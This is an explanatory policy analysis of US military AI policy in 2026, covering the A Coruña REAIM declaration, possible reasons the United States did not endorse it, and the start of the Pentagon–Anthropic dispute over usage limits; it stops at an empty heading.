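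In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian casualties, partly by having planners map where civilians were before an attack and analyse the risks to them. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon also cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

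Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). Rose and Allam also reported that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that criticism might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme. The death toll alone does not show how many people the programme would have saved, but current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of deaths.

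Members of Congress warned that the cuts might break the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). In September 2026 the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had helped found the group that met (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). US diplomats argue that AI will reduce unintentional harm in war, but the Pentagon will find it harder to show whether they are right with fewer staff and records on civilian casualties.

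### The dispute over speed

The main argument for the strategy is military competition. Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race". He did not name China, but Trump's AI Action Plan had already singled out Chinese influence as a problem. If a rival adopts AI sooner, its commanders may plan and act faster than American ones, so delay is a risk even if it never causes an accident. GAO, which has criticized how the Pentagon manages AI, agrees that US adversaries are investing heavily in the technology and that this threatens global security.

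The other argument is that the Pentagon is slow. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael has said the department historically deployed too little AI. He also said the Pentagon would match the pace of the American AI industry, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Some of the strategy's remedies carry little obvious danger. For example, Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's security approvals instead of repeating the checks.

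GAO also found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's testing policies did not consistently follow the practices that help deliver weapons on time. But one practice it recommended was involving testers earlier, which is difficult now that the Pentagon has cut the office that oversees them.

Warren and Norcross called the cuts to that office "costly and reckless". They recalled that Congress had created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. Their letter discusses weapons in general, not the AI strategy, but the same risk applies to AI that reaches combat units before anyone has found its faults.

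GAO's criticism is closer to Hegseth's own goal. GAO argues that the Pentagon must develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently", an idea the department put forward in 2022. Operators who do not trust a system may not use it, however quickly it arrives.

The central disagreement is therefore whether safeguards delay adoption or make it easier. The lapse of the responsible AI council offers some evidence for GAO's view. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration", and the Air Force had trouble getting information about other organisations' practices while building its own oversight. In these cases, less coordination did not save time. But the sample is small and concerns management problems, not weapons in combat.

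Hegseth's argument is most convincing for office software and other tools whose mistakes people can correct, and weakest for targeting, where a mistake may be irreversible. The strategy would have been easier to defend if he had set a different standard for such uses.

### The National Defense Strategy

On 23 January 2026, two weeks after the AI memo, the Pentagon published a new National Defense Strategy. The strategy dismissed the rules-based international order as an abstraction and accused earlier administrations of putting pledges to uphold it ahead of Americans' concrete interests. The passage is about foreign policy in general, not AI, so it does not establish how the United States would respond to any particular declaration. But the Biden administration had promoted voluntary rules for military AI partly to shape international norms, and the Pentagon's leaders now gave that goal much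 less weight.

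## February 2026: the A Coruña summit and its text

The third REAIM summit opened on 4 February 2026, twelve days after the Pentagon published its National Defense Strategy. Spain's foreign and defence ministries organised it with the A Coruña city council, and the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted. Spain aimed to take "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" to put principles that governments had already agreed on into practice, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*.

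The existing budget had set nothing aside for the postponed summit, so the Spanish cabinet authorised up to three million euros for it, but only on 16 December 2025, according to the Spanish Ministry of Finance's *Autorizados compromisos de gasto* (2025). RSIS thought governments had lost some momentum during the delay, while relations between the United States and Europe deteriorated.

More than 1,000 people from about 85 delegations took part, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an article in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa. A storm disrupted the ceremonies and forced the foreign minister's plane to return to Madrid before the closing session, so a senior official spoke in his place, as reported in The Diplomat in Spain's *Storm prevents Albares from participating in the world summit* (2026).

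The hosts were not opposed to military AI. Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, Spain's chief of the defence staff, called it an operational and strategic necessity, and defence companies demonstrated their products in an exhibition area. Some speakers shared the Pentagon's impatience, and the opening panel recommended shortening military procurement to keep up with the technology. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) objected that procurement takes time partly because officials use it to check that a system is safe and fit for service.

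The hosts also disagreed about the human role. López Calderón told the summit that a "human in the loop" was a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement for Spain's forces. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said the rule that a human must trigger the weapon was outdated, even for conventional weapons. He wanted rules that define responsibility across the whole chain of command, according to Ermert's *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War* (2026), a report for the German technology site heise online. His view on requiring a human in the loop was closer to that of the Pentagon, whose directive has never required one, than to López Calderón's.

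### The American delegation

The United States sent a delegation, but published accounts of the summit do not name its head or record a statement by it. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Summit 2026 Program* (2026) does not assign a session to any US delegation. American officials may still have spoken, since the programme lists most speakers without their employers and part of the summit was held in closed session.

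Several Americans from outside government were on the programme, including Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre.

Horowitz and Kahn wrote a week later that the US and Chinese delegations had been "substantially smaller" than in Seoul. They gave no numbers, and the hosts had asked every government for a small team, generally "1 + 2" (presumably a head of delegation and two others), according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Program (Tentative)*. The size of the US delegation is therefore weak evidence of disengagement, though it fits Just Security's prediction before the summit that the United States would not actively drive the discussions this time.

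### The 28 paragraphs

*Pathways to Action* has 28 numbered paragraphs. In the first six, the endorsing states describe the benefits and risks of military AI and the purpose of REAIM. They also "note" related work elsewhere, including UN resolution 80/58, which the United States had voted against two months earlier.

Paragraph 7 introduces 21 recommendations, which cover law and general practice (paragraphs 8 to 12), national measures (13 to 21), international cooperation (22 to 24), and work with industry, academia and civil society (25 to 28). Press reports referred to 20 principles, perhaps leaving out the last recommendation because it concerns the hosts of future summits.

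A hypothetical strike shows what the main recommendations would mean in practice. An army officer approves a target recommended by software, and the building turns out to be a school.

**Accountability.** Under paragraph 10, states and individuals bear legal and ethical responsibility, "rather than machines and algorithms", so the army could not blame the software. States should also avoid "accountability gaps", which could open if the officer said she had trusted the software while its developers said she had made the decision. Accountability extends to omissions, so a commander who never had the software checked might also have to answer for the strike. Paragraph 20 adds practical measures such as clear chains of command, digital forensics and reviews after an operation.

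Paragraph 12 of the declaration says that decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How much a human should be involved depends on the operational context, the system's function and capabilities, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. If an officer at the end of a long shift had only twenty seconds per target, her approval would hardly count as judgement. But the declaration sets no minimum time and no maximum number of targets, so her army could still argue that its arrangements were appropriate.

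This flexible approach is similar to the American standard of appropriate levels of human judgment. The A Coruña text is closer to US policy than the Seoul Blueprint in one respect, because it never uses the phrase "human control", whereas the Blueprint mentioned human control over the use of force. The omission is striking because Spain, the host, had campaigned for control. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in its closing statement, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), that AI development must preserve human responsibility and control at all times.

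Under paragraph 15, the army should have tested the software for a defined use, with requirements proportionate to the expected benefits and risks. If the testers had tried it only on tank columns in open country, they would have had no basis for approving its use in a city. Governments should also write testing requirements into their doctrine and procurement rules.

The companion recommendation on risk assessments is weaker. Under paragraph 14, governments need only "consider" them, although Revista Española de Defensa listed "conducting" them before deployment among the declaration's measures.

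Under paragraph 16, states should conduct legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare that use AI, each following its own international obligations and national procedures. The drafters did not settle whether software that only recommends targets is a weapon, means or method of warfare, so a government might argue that it is none of these.

**Audit trails and incident reports.** An audit trail is a record of how people built and used a system. After the strike, it could help investigators find out whether the data were wrong, the software misread them or the officer ignored a warning. Paragraph 18 calls for such records throughout a system's life, along with ways to report incidents and learn from them. It does not specify who should receive the reports, so a government could keep all of them from other countries and the public.

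Paragraph 21 encourages governments to appoint a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate policy at home and cooperation abroad. The Pentagon already had a responsible AI team, though most of its posts were vacant that month.

**Sharing information.** Paragraph 23 covers voluntary measures to build confidence between states. Governments could exchange national policies and methods of legal review, hold joint exercises, or visit each other's facilities. They should also consider ways to communicate in a crisis, which would matter if the mistaken strike had hit another country's troops and that country suspected a deliberate attack. But the paragraph limits the main exchanges to what is consistent with national security, and each government decides what is consistent.

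The remaining paragraphs include some newer concerns. Paragraph 11 covers the possibility that AI capabilities will advance faster than methods for checking them, and mentions artificial general intelligence and "even" superintelligence. Paragraph 17 covers data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data that a system learns from or uses.

Paragraphs 25 to 27 of the declaration concern companies, which build much of the technology. At the summit, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. According to UNIDIR (2026), Microsoft and Hitachi America collaborated on the guidelines, so American industry took part in the wider effort even though the United States did not endorse the declaration.

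Just Security judged the A Coruña document more prescriptive than the Blueprint. This description fits the recommendations on testing, record-keeping and staffing, since an outsider with access could check whether a ministry had followed them. It fits the human role less well, because the document still leaves that almost entirely to each government's judgement.

### What the text leaves out

The document does not ban any weapon. Autonomous weapons appear only once, where the endorsing states note the work of the CCW expert group. A government could therefore endorse the text and continue to develop any weapon it considered lawful.

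The A Coruña declaration also provides no way to verify compliance. Endorsing states do not have to accept inspections, report on their progress or explain themselves if another state accuses them of ignoring the recommendations. The Political Declaration had the same weakness, but its members promised to publish appropriate information about how they were carrying it out.

The drafters had more ambitious ideas available in *Responsible by Design* (2025), which the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) presented five months before the summit. The Dutch government had launched this expert group in 2023 to develop guidance on military AI. The report's title refers to building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the first plans instead of adding them at the end, an approach that paragraph 9 adopts.

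The commission made five core recommendations. RSIS compared them with the A Coruña text and found two of them there.

| Commission's recommendation | A Coruña text |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Included, in paragraphs 8 to 10 |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life | Included, in paragraphs 12, 15 and 19 to 21 |
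| Conclude a binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons | Absent |
| Establish a permanent dialogue | Absent |
| Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge | Absent |

RSIS's verdict on the expert network is a little harsh, because under paragraph 24 governments should promote regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which would serve some of the same purposes without a central body. RSIS thought that states had avoided new international bodies because of their running costs.

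The A Coruña document does not mention nuclear weapons. The omission is more significant because the Seoul Blueprint had included a non-binding clause on human control of them. Support for a nuclear rule extended beyond campaigners against autonomous weapons. According to UNODA's *Responsible by Design*, Horowitz, who sat on the commission and has defended the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, spoke at a UN event about the need for a binding instrument on human control of nuclear weapons. At the summit, another commissioner, Denise Garcia, called for a ban on the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

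RSIS did not find the omission surprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. But that cannot fully explain it, because the United States had endorsed the clause in 2024. The drafters may also have dropped the clause to win over China, whose main objection in Seoul was to the nuclear wording, but China did not endorse the declaration.

### Who endorsed it

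On the closing day, 35 states endorsed the document. Victoria Waldersee of Reuters described them as around a third of the participants, but 35 out of 85 is about two-fifths. Just Security later counted 39, and RSIS reported 40 on 26 February. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45, the highest known total, but the list is undated and may not be the total in December.

Even with the latecomers, support was lower than for the earlier documents.

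| Summit | States taking part | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | No firm figure | 57 to just over 60, depending on the source | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | About 85 | 35 on the day, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Reuters reported that China had endorsed neither earlier document, but China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023. The A Coruña declaration was therefore the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China endorsed, as RSIS pointed out.

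Most US allies endorsed the declaration, though the United States did not. Spain's list of endorsing states includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, among them Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines also endorsed the text, as did Ukraine, which was using military AI in a war. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states on the list.

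The other NATO members missing from the list are Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the three Baltic states may have hesitated to endorse a text that the United States had not endorsed, because they border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, though Finland and Norway also border Russia and both endorsed it. Such hesitation would fit what attendees told Reuters about transatlantic tension.

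India, Israel and Russia are also absent from the list. So are many countries with much smaller armed forces, whose absence may mean little. Defence Minister Margarita Robles met her counterparts from Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, Mauritania and North Macedonia in A Coruña, but of these only Kenya is on the list.

### China's position

Neither Washington nor Beijing published a reason for its decision, and Just Security found no official explanation from any other state. China did state its general position at the summit. Li Chijiang, a deputy director-general in the foreign ministry's arms control department, led its delegation and called for "human-centered" military AI, according to a ministry summary reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

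Li said countries should abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage, keep weapon systems under human control at all times, and support the UN's role. He also said China would avoid an AI arms race, although it would continue to bring AI into its armed forces. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already urged governments to seek consensus on regulating military AI.

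China's stated position was almost the reverse of the American one on two important questions. The United States opposed a larger UN role and had long resisted "human control" as a standard. The two governments therefore did not share an objection, although China might not accept strict limits in practice.

The fullest account of China's reasons comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*. According to Geopolitechs's summary, Jin argued that China considered phrases such as "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would entrench Western technological dominance, and wanted room to develop its own systems. He thought Washington and Beijing both worried that a rival could break the rules and no one could prove it. The newspaper is state-controlled, so his analysis may reflect official thinking, but it is not a government statement.

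## Why the United States did not endorse: the explanations tested

No US official is on record explaining why the United States did not endorse the A Coruña document. Shortly after the summit, Just Security found no official statement from any state about its decision, and no later statement from the State Department or the Pentagon is known. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), which Just Security published at the end of July, described the United States as less supportive of REAIM than before, but it cited no official reason either.

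Journalists, researchers and delegates have offered five explanations: opposition to global governance of AI, unease at the document's more concrete commitments, a conflict with the Pentagon's January strategy, the quarrel with European allies, and unwillingness to accept limits that China and Russia do not accept. All five are inferences. Some draw on official American statements about the UN or the Pentagon's own work, but none of those statements mentions the A Coruña document.

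Any explanation also has to account for why the United States endorsed the Seoul Blueprint in September 2024 but not its successor 17 months later. In between, the administration changed, the drafters made the text more specific, the Pentagon adopted a new AI strategy, and relations with Europe got worse. Other conditions stayed the same, so they cannot explain the reversal by themselves: the document was still non-binding, China still did not endorse it, and the organisers still did not invite Russia.

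### The A Coruña document beside the American one

If the A Coruña document contained something Washington could not accept, comparing it with the United States' own Political Declaration should help identify the problem. The table compares the recommendations that REAIM published in 2026 with the ten measures, introduction and closing commitments of the Political Declaration, as published by the U.S. State Department in November 2023. Numbers in brackets are paragraph and measure numbers.

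| Subject | A Coruña document | Political Declaration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law | Comply with applicable law, including humanitarian and human rights law (8) | Comply with applicable law, in particular humanitarian law (introduction, 2) | Human rights law is new |
| Legal reviews | Conduct reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare that use AI (16) | Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, for all military AI (2) | A Coruña is firmer, the Declaration wider |
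| Responsibility | States and individuals are responsible, not machines; clear chains of command (10, 19, 20) | A responsible human chain of command; appropriate care by staff (introduction, 5) | A Coruña is more detailed |
| Decision support | Software supports human judgement and does not replace it (12) | Training that allows context-informed judgments (7) | Partly new |
| Training | Training, and a familiarisation phase before operational use (13) | Training on a system's limits and on automation bias (7) | Close match |
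| Testing | Robust testing for defined uses, in proportion to benefits and risks (15) | Rigorous testing for defined uses throughout a system's life; checks on systems that keep learning (8, 9) | The Declaration goes further |
| Records | Audit trails and documentation (18) | Methods, data and documentation that defence staff can audit (6) | Close match |
| Bias | Recognise unintended bias as a challenge (11) | Take proactive steps to minimise it (4) | The Declaration goes further |
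| Senior oversight | No specific recommendation | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses (3) | Only in the Declaration |
| Switching systems off | No recommendation | Safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system (10) | Only in the Declaration |
| Risk assessments | Consider them before deployment, and update them (14) | Careful consideration of risks and benefits (introduction) | Mostly new |
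| Incident reports | Mechanisms to report incidents and learn from them (18) | No measure | New |
| Data security | Protect data against poisoning and other manipulation (17) | No specific measure | New |
| National focal point | Encourage the appointment of one (21) | No measure | New |
| Sharing information | Voluntary exchanges of policies and review methods, visits, crisis communication (23) | Release "appropriate information" on implementation; continue discussions (closing commitments) | Partly new |
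| Advanced AI | Anticipate advances, including superintelligence, that outpace methods of checking (11) | No measure | New |
| Help for other countries | Regional centres, shared knowledge, technology cooperation (24) | No measure, though the working groups planned such help | New in writing |
| Industry | Joint research and outreach to national companies (25–27) | No measure | New |

Five of the Declaration's ten measures, those on law, auditing, training, defined uses and testing, have close counterparts in the A Coruña document. The American text is stricter in several places, most clearly on deactivation. A government that endorsed only the A Coruña document could field a drone with no off switch without contradicting any particular paragraph of it.

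The Declaration is also worded more firmly than the A Coruña document. States that endorsed the Declaration promised that they "will" implement its measures. The A Coruña document only invites states, companies and others to act "as applicable", and many of its recommendations begin with "encourage", "consider" or "promote". In this respect, the United States had already made a firmer political promise than the one it declined in 2026.

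Most of the new items would have required little of the United States. The Pentagon could have kept its incident reports secret. It already had a responsible AI team that could serve as a focal point, and it could have withheld any information whose release it considered a threat to national security.

Human rights law is the addition most likely to raise a legal objection. India objected to applying it in a similar context in November 2025, when it voted for UN resolution 80/58 as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs. In its explanation of vote, India (2025) said that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that it does not accept obligations under human rights law there, including for military AI. REAIM takes no votes on individual paragraphs, and the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows only which states endorsed the whole declaration. India is not on it. The reference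 to human rights law may have been enough to keep India from endorsing the declaration, but India had not endorsed the 2023 Call to Action either, so it may have had other reasons.

There is little sign that the United States shared this objection. When it explained its own vote on the same resolution, it did not mention human rights law. American diplomats are usually explicit about wording they dislike. In another explanation of vote that autumn, the United States listed sixteen resolutions and dissociated itself from their text because they referred to gender, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals or the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN agreement. The A Coruña document mentions none of the three.

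The mention of superintelligence may have irritated US officials more, since Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council a few months earlier that "so-called existential risk" was an ideological fixation. But the paragraph says only that capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them, and no published account reports that US officials complained about it.

The Biden administration wrote the Political Declaration, and the Trump administration let its meetings lapse, so a match with the Declaration doesn't prove that Trump's officials found the same content acceptable. But in November 2025 those officials cited Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's ethical principles as proof of American leadership. Both also require testing, trained staff and systems that people can switch off. The administration could hardly have objected to the requirements themselves, though it may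 have objected to other governments recommending them.

### Opposition to global governance of AI

This explanation has the most official support, though only by analogy. In its 2025 explanation of vote, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" but welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN. REAIM is outside the UN, so the stated policy, taken literally, gave the United States no reason to decline to endorse the declaration.

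The document did have some connection to the UN. In paragraph 3 the endorsing states "note" the secretary-general's report on military AI and two General Assembly resolutions. The United States had voted for the first, 79/239, and against the second, 80/58. In UN usage "note" signals neither approval nor disapproval, so endorsement would not have reversed the American vote against 80/58. Endorsing would still have been awkward, because the text listed that resolution among related developments and the United States had called the resolution's approach a potential "gross violation of national sovereignty" three months earlier.

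The Seoul Blueprint had named the American initiative, the Political Declaration, among the efforts that should complement each other, but the A Coruña document does not mention it. The drafters may have had nothing to report, because paragraph 3 of the document covers developments since the Seoul summit and the Political Declaration's process had stopped in early 2025.

A more serious worry for Washington would have been what REAIM might lead to. Paragraph 2 describes the summits as a place to "incubate and nurture ideas" that reinforce parallel initiatives, and this had already happened once. Immediately after the Seoul summit, as Just Security recounted, its co-hosts took the subject to the General Assembly. A year later they proposed the exchanges in Geneva that the United States opposed. An official who feared a path towards a global regime could reasonably have seen REAIM as the start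 of one. Spain did little to discourage this view. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs stressed its commitment to multilateralism in its closing statement and placed the summit in a series of efforts that included the Assembly's resolutions.

The United States has still treated the REAIM and UN tracks differently. It sent a delegation to A Coruña, but Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that it was absent from the UN exchanges in June. In July, Just Security observed that Washington had not rejected REAIM in the way it had rejected a UN role in governing AI.

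The administration supported other international AI declarations in 2026, so it was not avoiding them in general. In June the State Department published the names of nearly three dozen countries that had signed an AI declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains. The signatories committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

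These texts came after the summit and neither is about military use of AI, so they are indirect evidence about the February decision. But they rule out the simplest version of the explanation, that the administration would not join any international statement on AI. They fit much better with a narrower version, in which the administration joined statements that it led and that served its own policy, but distrusted those that other governments led and that might feed into UN rules.

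### More concrete commitments

The organisers deliberately made the 2026 text more specific. Before the summit, Just Security wrote that the Seoul Blueprint gave little detail on how governments should carry out its principles, and that the organisers had recognised this and planned to devote the new document to implementation.

Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Reuters that some were still uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Her remark deserves weight because she advised on the process, but she did not name the United States and may have meant any of the fifty or so non-endorsing states. Just Security similarly argued that the major powers' absence "cannot be decoupled" from the shift towards more detailed measures, but it inferred this from the timing and the content of the text.

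The comparison with the Political Declaration weakens the explanation, because most of the concrete measures were old ones for the United States. So do the choices of other governments with strong armed forces:

- **Britain** had refused the Paris statement in February 2025 alongside the United States. London was evidently willing to reject an AI declaration that it disliked, and it endorsed this one.
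- **France** is a nuclear power that develops its own weapons. It had voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command two months earlier, so it too was selective.
- **Ukraine** was fighting a war in which both sides used AI, and had more to lose than almost anyone from rules that delay new weapons.
- **South Korea** faces a hostile neighbour and has an advanced defence industry. As a co-host it could hardly have stayed off the list, though, so its endorsement proves less than the other three.

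All four governments apparently believed they could endorse the recommendations and still develop the weapons they wanted. They may also have had diplomatic reasons. Ukraine, for example, depends on European support and would have gained little by refusing a text that most of Europe backed.

Critics can judge a government against even a non-binding commitment, and in this respect the United States was in a different position from Britain or France. In 2025 the Pentagon had cut its weapons-testing office and ended its programme to reduce civilian casualties. If it had then endorsed paragraphs on robust testing, risk assessment and investigations after an operation, members of Congress and campaigners could have cited them against it. The vaguer Seoul text would have been much harder to use against it. This version of the explanation is plausible, but it depends more on what the Pentagon was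 doing in 2026 than on how specific the document was.

### The January strategy

Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy 27 days before the declaration's launch. The contrast between the two documents is easy to see, but nobody in the US government has publicly connected them, so this explanation is also an inference.

*Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), a commentary for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, describes two ways of thinking about military AI. In the first, success means fielding systems before competitors do, and governments measure it by speed, scale and rates of adoption. In the second, success means complying with the law and reducing risk before a system enters service. Ariga treats the January strategy as a model case of the first and REAIM as an example of the second, and argues that the strategy turns deliberation and layered review into liabilities,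 but says the two approaches are not inherently incompatible.

If a company releases a new AI model on 1 March, the strategy requires the Pentagon to get it to planners by 31 March. Under the A Coruña document, testers should first validate the model for a defined use, someone should consider a risk assessment, and the planners should go through "a structured training and familiarisation phase". A well-staffed department could perhaps do all this in 30 days for a tool that summarises documents, but it would be very difficult for software that recommends targets. Hegseth had also told his staff to treat slow testing and certification as blockers.

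A second point of friction is paragraph 26, under which governments should make their own companies more aware of REAIM's principles. The Pentagon was about to insist that AI suppliers drop their restrictions on lawful military uses, so promoting an international code of responsible use to those companies at the same time would have been odd.

But the strategy and the A Coruña declaration do not contradict each other outright. The strategy left in place Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing, and the declaration lets each government decide what is proportionate. The United States had also told the First Committee that AI would reduce unintentional harm in war, and the declaration's opening paragraph makes nearly the same claim.

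The strategy is also better understood as a product of the same change in policy than as its cause, because the Trump administration had let the Political Declaration lapse in early 2025 and voted against the UN resolutions that November, well before Hegseth signed the strategy memo. Just Security read it this way before the summit opened, citing the strategy and the new National Defense Strategy to conclude that the administration was not interested in building international norms or in helping others to apply the principles of responsible AI. That judgement is more persuasive because it was made before the outcome was known, although the article predicted a passive American delegation and did not say whether the United States would endorse the text.

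### The quarrel with European allies

Reuters reported that attendees blamed transatlantic tension for some countries' reluctance to sign. Horowitz and Kahn developed this point, arguing that a government unsure how its relations with Washington will change finds it hard to sign a statement of principle that the great powers might oppose. Ariga made a similar argument about states unsure of their future relations with the United States or China.

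Other governments' fear of American disapproval helps to explain why fewer states endorsed the document than in Seoul, and perhaps why Poland and the Baltic states did not endorse it. It does not explain the United States' own decision.

The quarrel could have affected Washington directly. The worst dispute that winter was over Greenland, the self-governing Danish territory that Trump wanted to acquire, and it peaked in January 2026. American officials might not have wanted to give a European host a diplomatic success weeks later. However, neither the Reuters report nor Horowitz and Kahn's analysis mentions Greenland, and no official has linked it to the summit.

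The pattern of American decisions also fits this explanation poorly. The United States had turned against the UN resolution on military AI by November 2025, before the Greenland dispute reached its height. South Korea had helped to lead REAIM from the start, so the project was not purely European. Washington also continued to work with the summits' founders on AI where it saw an advantage. Ariga names South Korea and the Netherlands as key players in both Pax Silica and REAIM. Bad relations with Europe probably made refusing easier, because the administration had less goodwill to protect, but there is no evidence that they caused the refusal.

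### Limits that rivals do not accept

At the summit, Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In this problem from game theory, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. For military AI, the idea is that each government gains an advantage by showing less restraint than its rivals, although all of them would be safer if they all showed restraint.

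Brekelmans was describing governments in general and did not offer this as an explanation of the American decision. But he told Reuters that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use, and that "the two go hand-in-hand". The Netherlands endorsed the document.

Jin Liang of the state-controlled *Beijing Daily* did apply the idea to the United States, in an analysis that Geopolitechs summarised. Jin thought Washington feared that international rules would slow American development of the technology and end its lead. He also suggested that Washington preferred to write rules within a small circle of allies, and the later Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations fit that fairly well. But he said the United States refused "binding" rules, and the A Coruña document was not binding. A Chinese state newspaper also has an interest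 in presenting American policy as a bid for dominance.

Jin also believed that both governments considered the declaration too general to be worth signing, while Just Security thought it was too specific for them. The two readings cannot both be right about the same clauses, and the public evidence does not show which, if either, reflects what American officials thought.

Rivalry with China and Russia is very unlikely to be a sufficient explanation for the refusal. The United States endorsed the Seoul Blueprint in 2024 even though China did not. It also launched its own Political Declaration without China or Russia and spent a year recruiting other states to it. Russia could not have endorsed a REAIM document because the organisers had not invited it. Ukraine and South Korea both endorsed the A Coruña text although their dangerous neighbours, Russia and North Korea, had not.

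The dilemma also requires that restraint put a country at a disadvantage. A ban on some class of weapon might do so, but most of the A Coruña recommendations concern testing, training and record-keeping, which an army has reason to want because a faulty system can kill its own soldiers or fail in battle. The dilemma applies only if a government believes that these precautions cause a decisive delay, and Hegseth came close to saying so in January. If that belief explains the decision, then what changed after 2024 was the American view of speed, and this explanation is hard to distinguish from the one based on Hegseth's strategy.

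A later event offers some support for the view that rivalry with China played a role. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, although neither government explained how this would work. The administration thus accepted a principle of restraint when China accepted it too, but it may equally have preferred a deal between leaders to a document drafted by middle powers. A president can pursue both, as Biden did in 2024, when he endorsed the Seoul text without China in September and reached an understanding with Xi on nuclear weapons in November.

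### What can and cannot be told apart

The quarrel with Europe and the absence of China and Russia are the weakest of the five explanations. Either may have made the American decision easier, but the quarrel mostly explains how other states behaved, and China and Russia were already absent when the United States endorsed the Seoul text. An objection to human rights law is plausible for India, but nothing American diplomats said about the similar UN resolution supports it as an explanation for the United States.

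A change of priorities in Washington fits the evidence best. From early 2025 the administration saw little value, and some risk, in shared rules for military AI that it did not lead. This explains the lapse of the Political Declaration, the votes at the UN and the decision in A Coruña, as well as the declarations that the United States did join. The same attitude could have led the administration to object to the document's links with the UN, its concrete commitments, or its emphasis on testing and oversight so soon after Hegseth's memo. The decision alone cannot show which of these objections mattered, because an administration with all three would have acted the same way.

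The negotiating record might show which explanation is right. Just Security expected ministers to finalise the text on the second day of the summit, so delegations could probably request changes until late in the process. An American request to delete paragraph 3 would suggest that the UN was the reason for the refusal, while a request to weaken the paragraphs on testing and audit trails would suggest that the strategy was. If the United States sent no comments, it may have had no particular objection to the document and simply not thought it worth endorsing.

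## "Any lawful use" in practice: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

Three weeks after the A Coruña summit, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, were in a contract dispute over who sets limits on military AI. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

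A contract binds the parties that sign it, unlike a summit declaration, which no court can enforce. But a contract covers only one supplier's product, and the customer can buy from someone else.

### Anthropic's two limits

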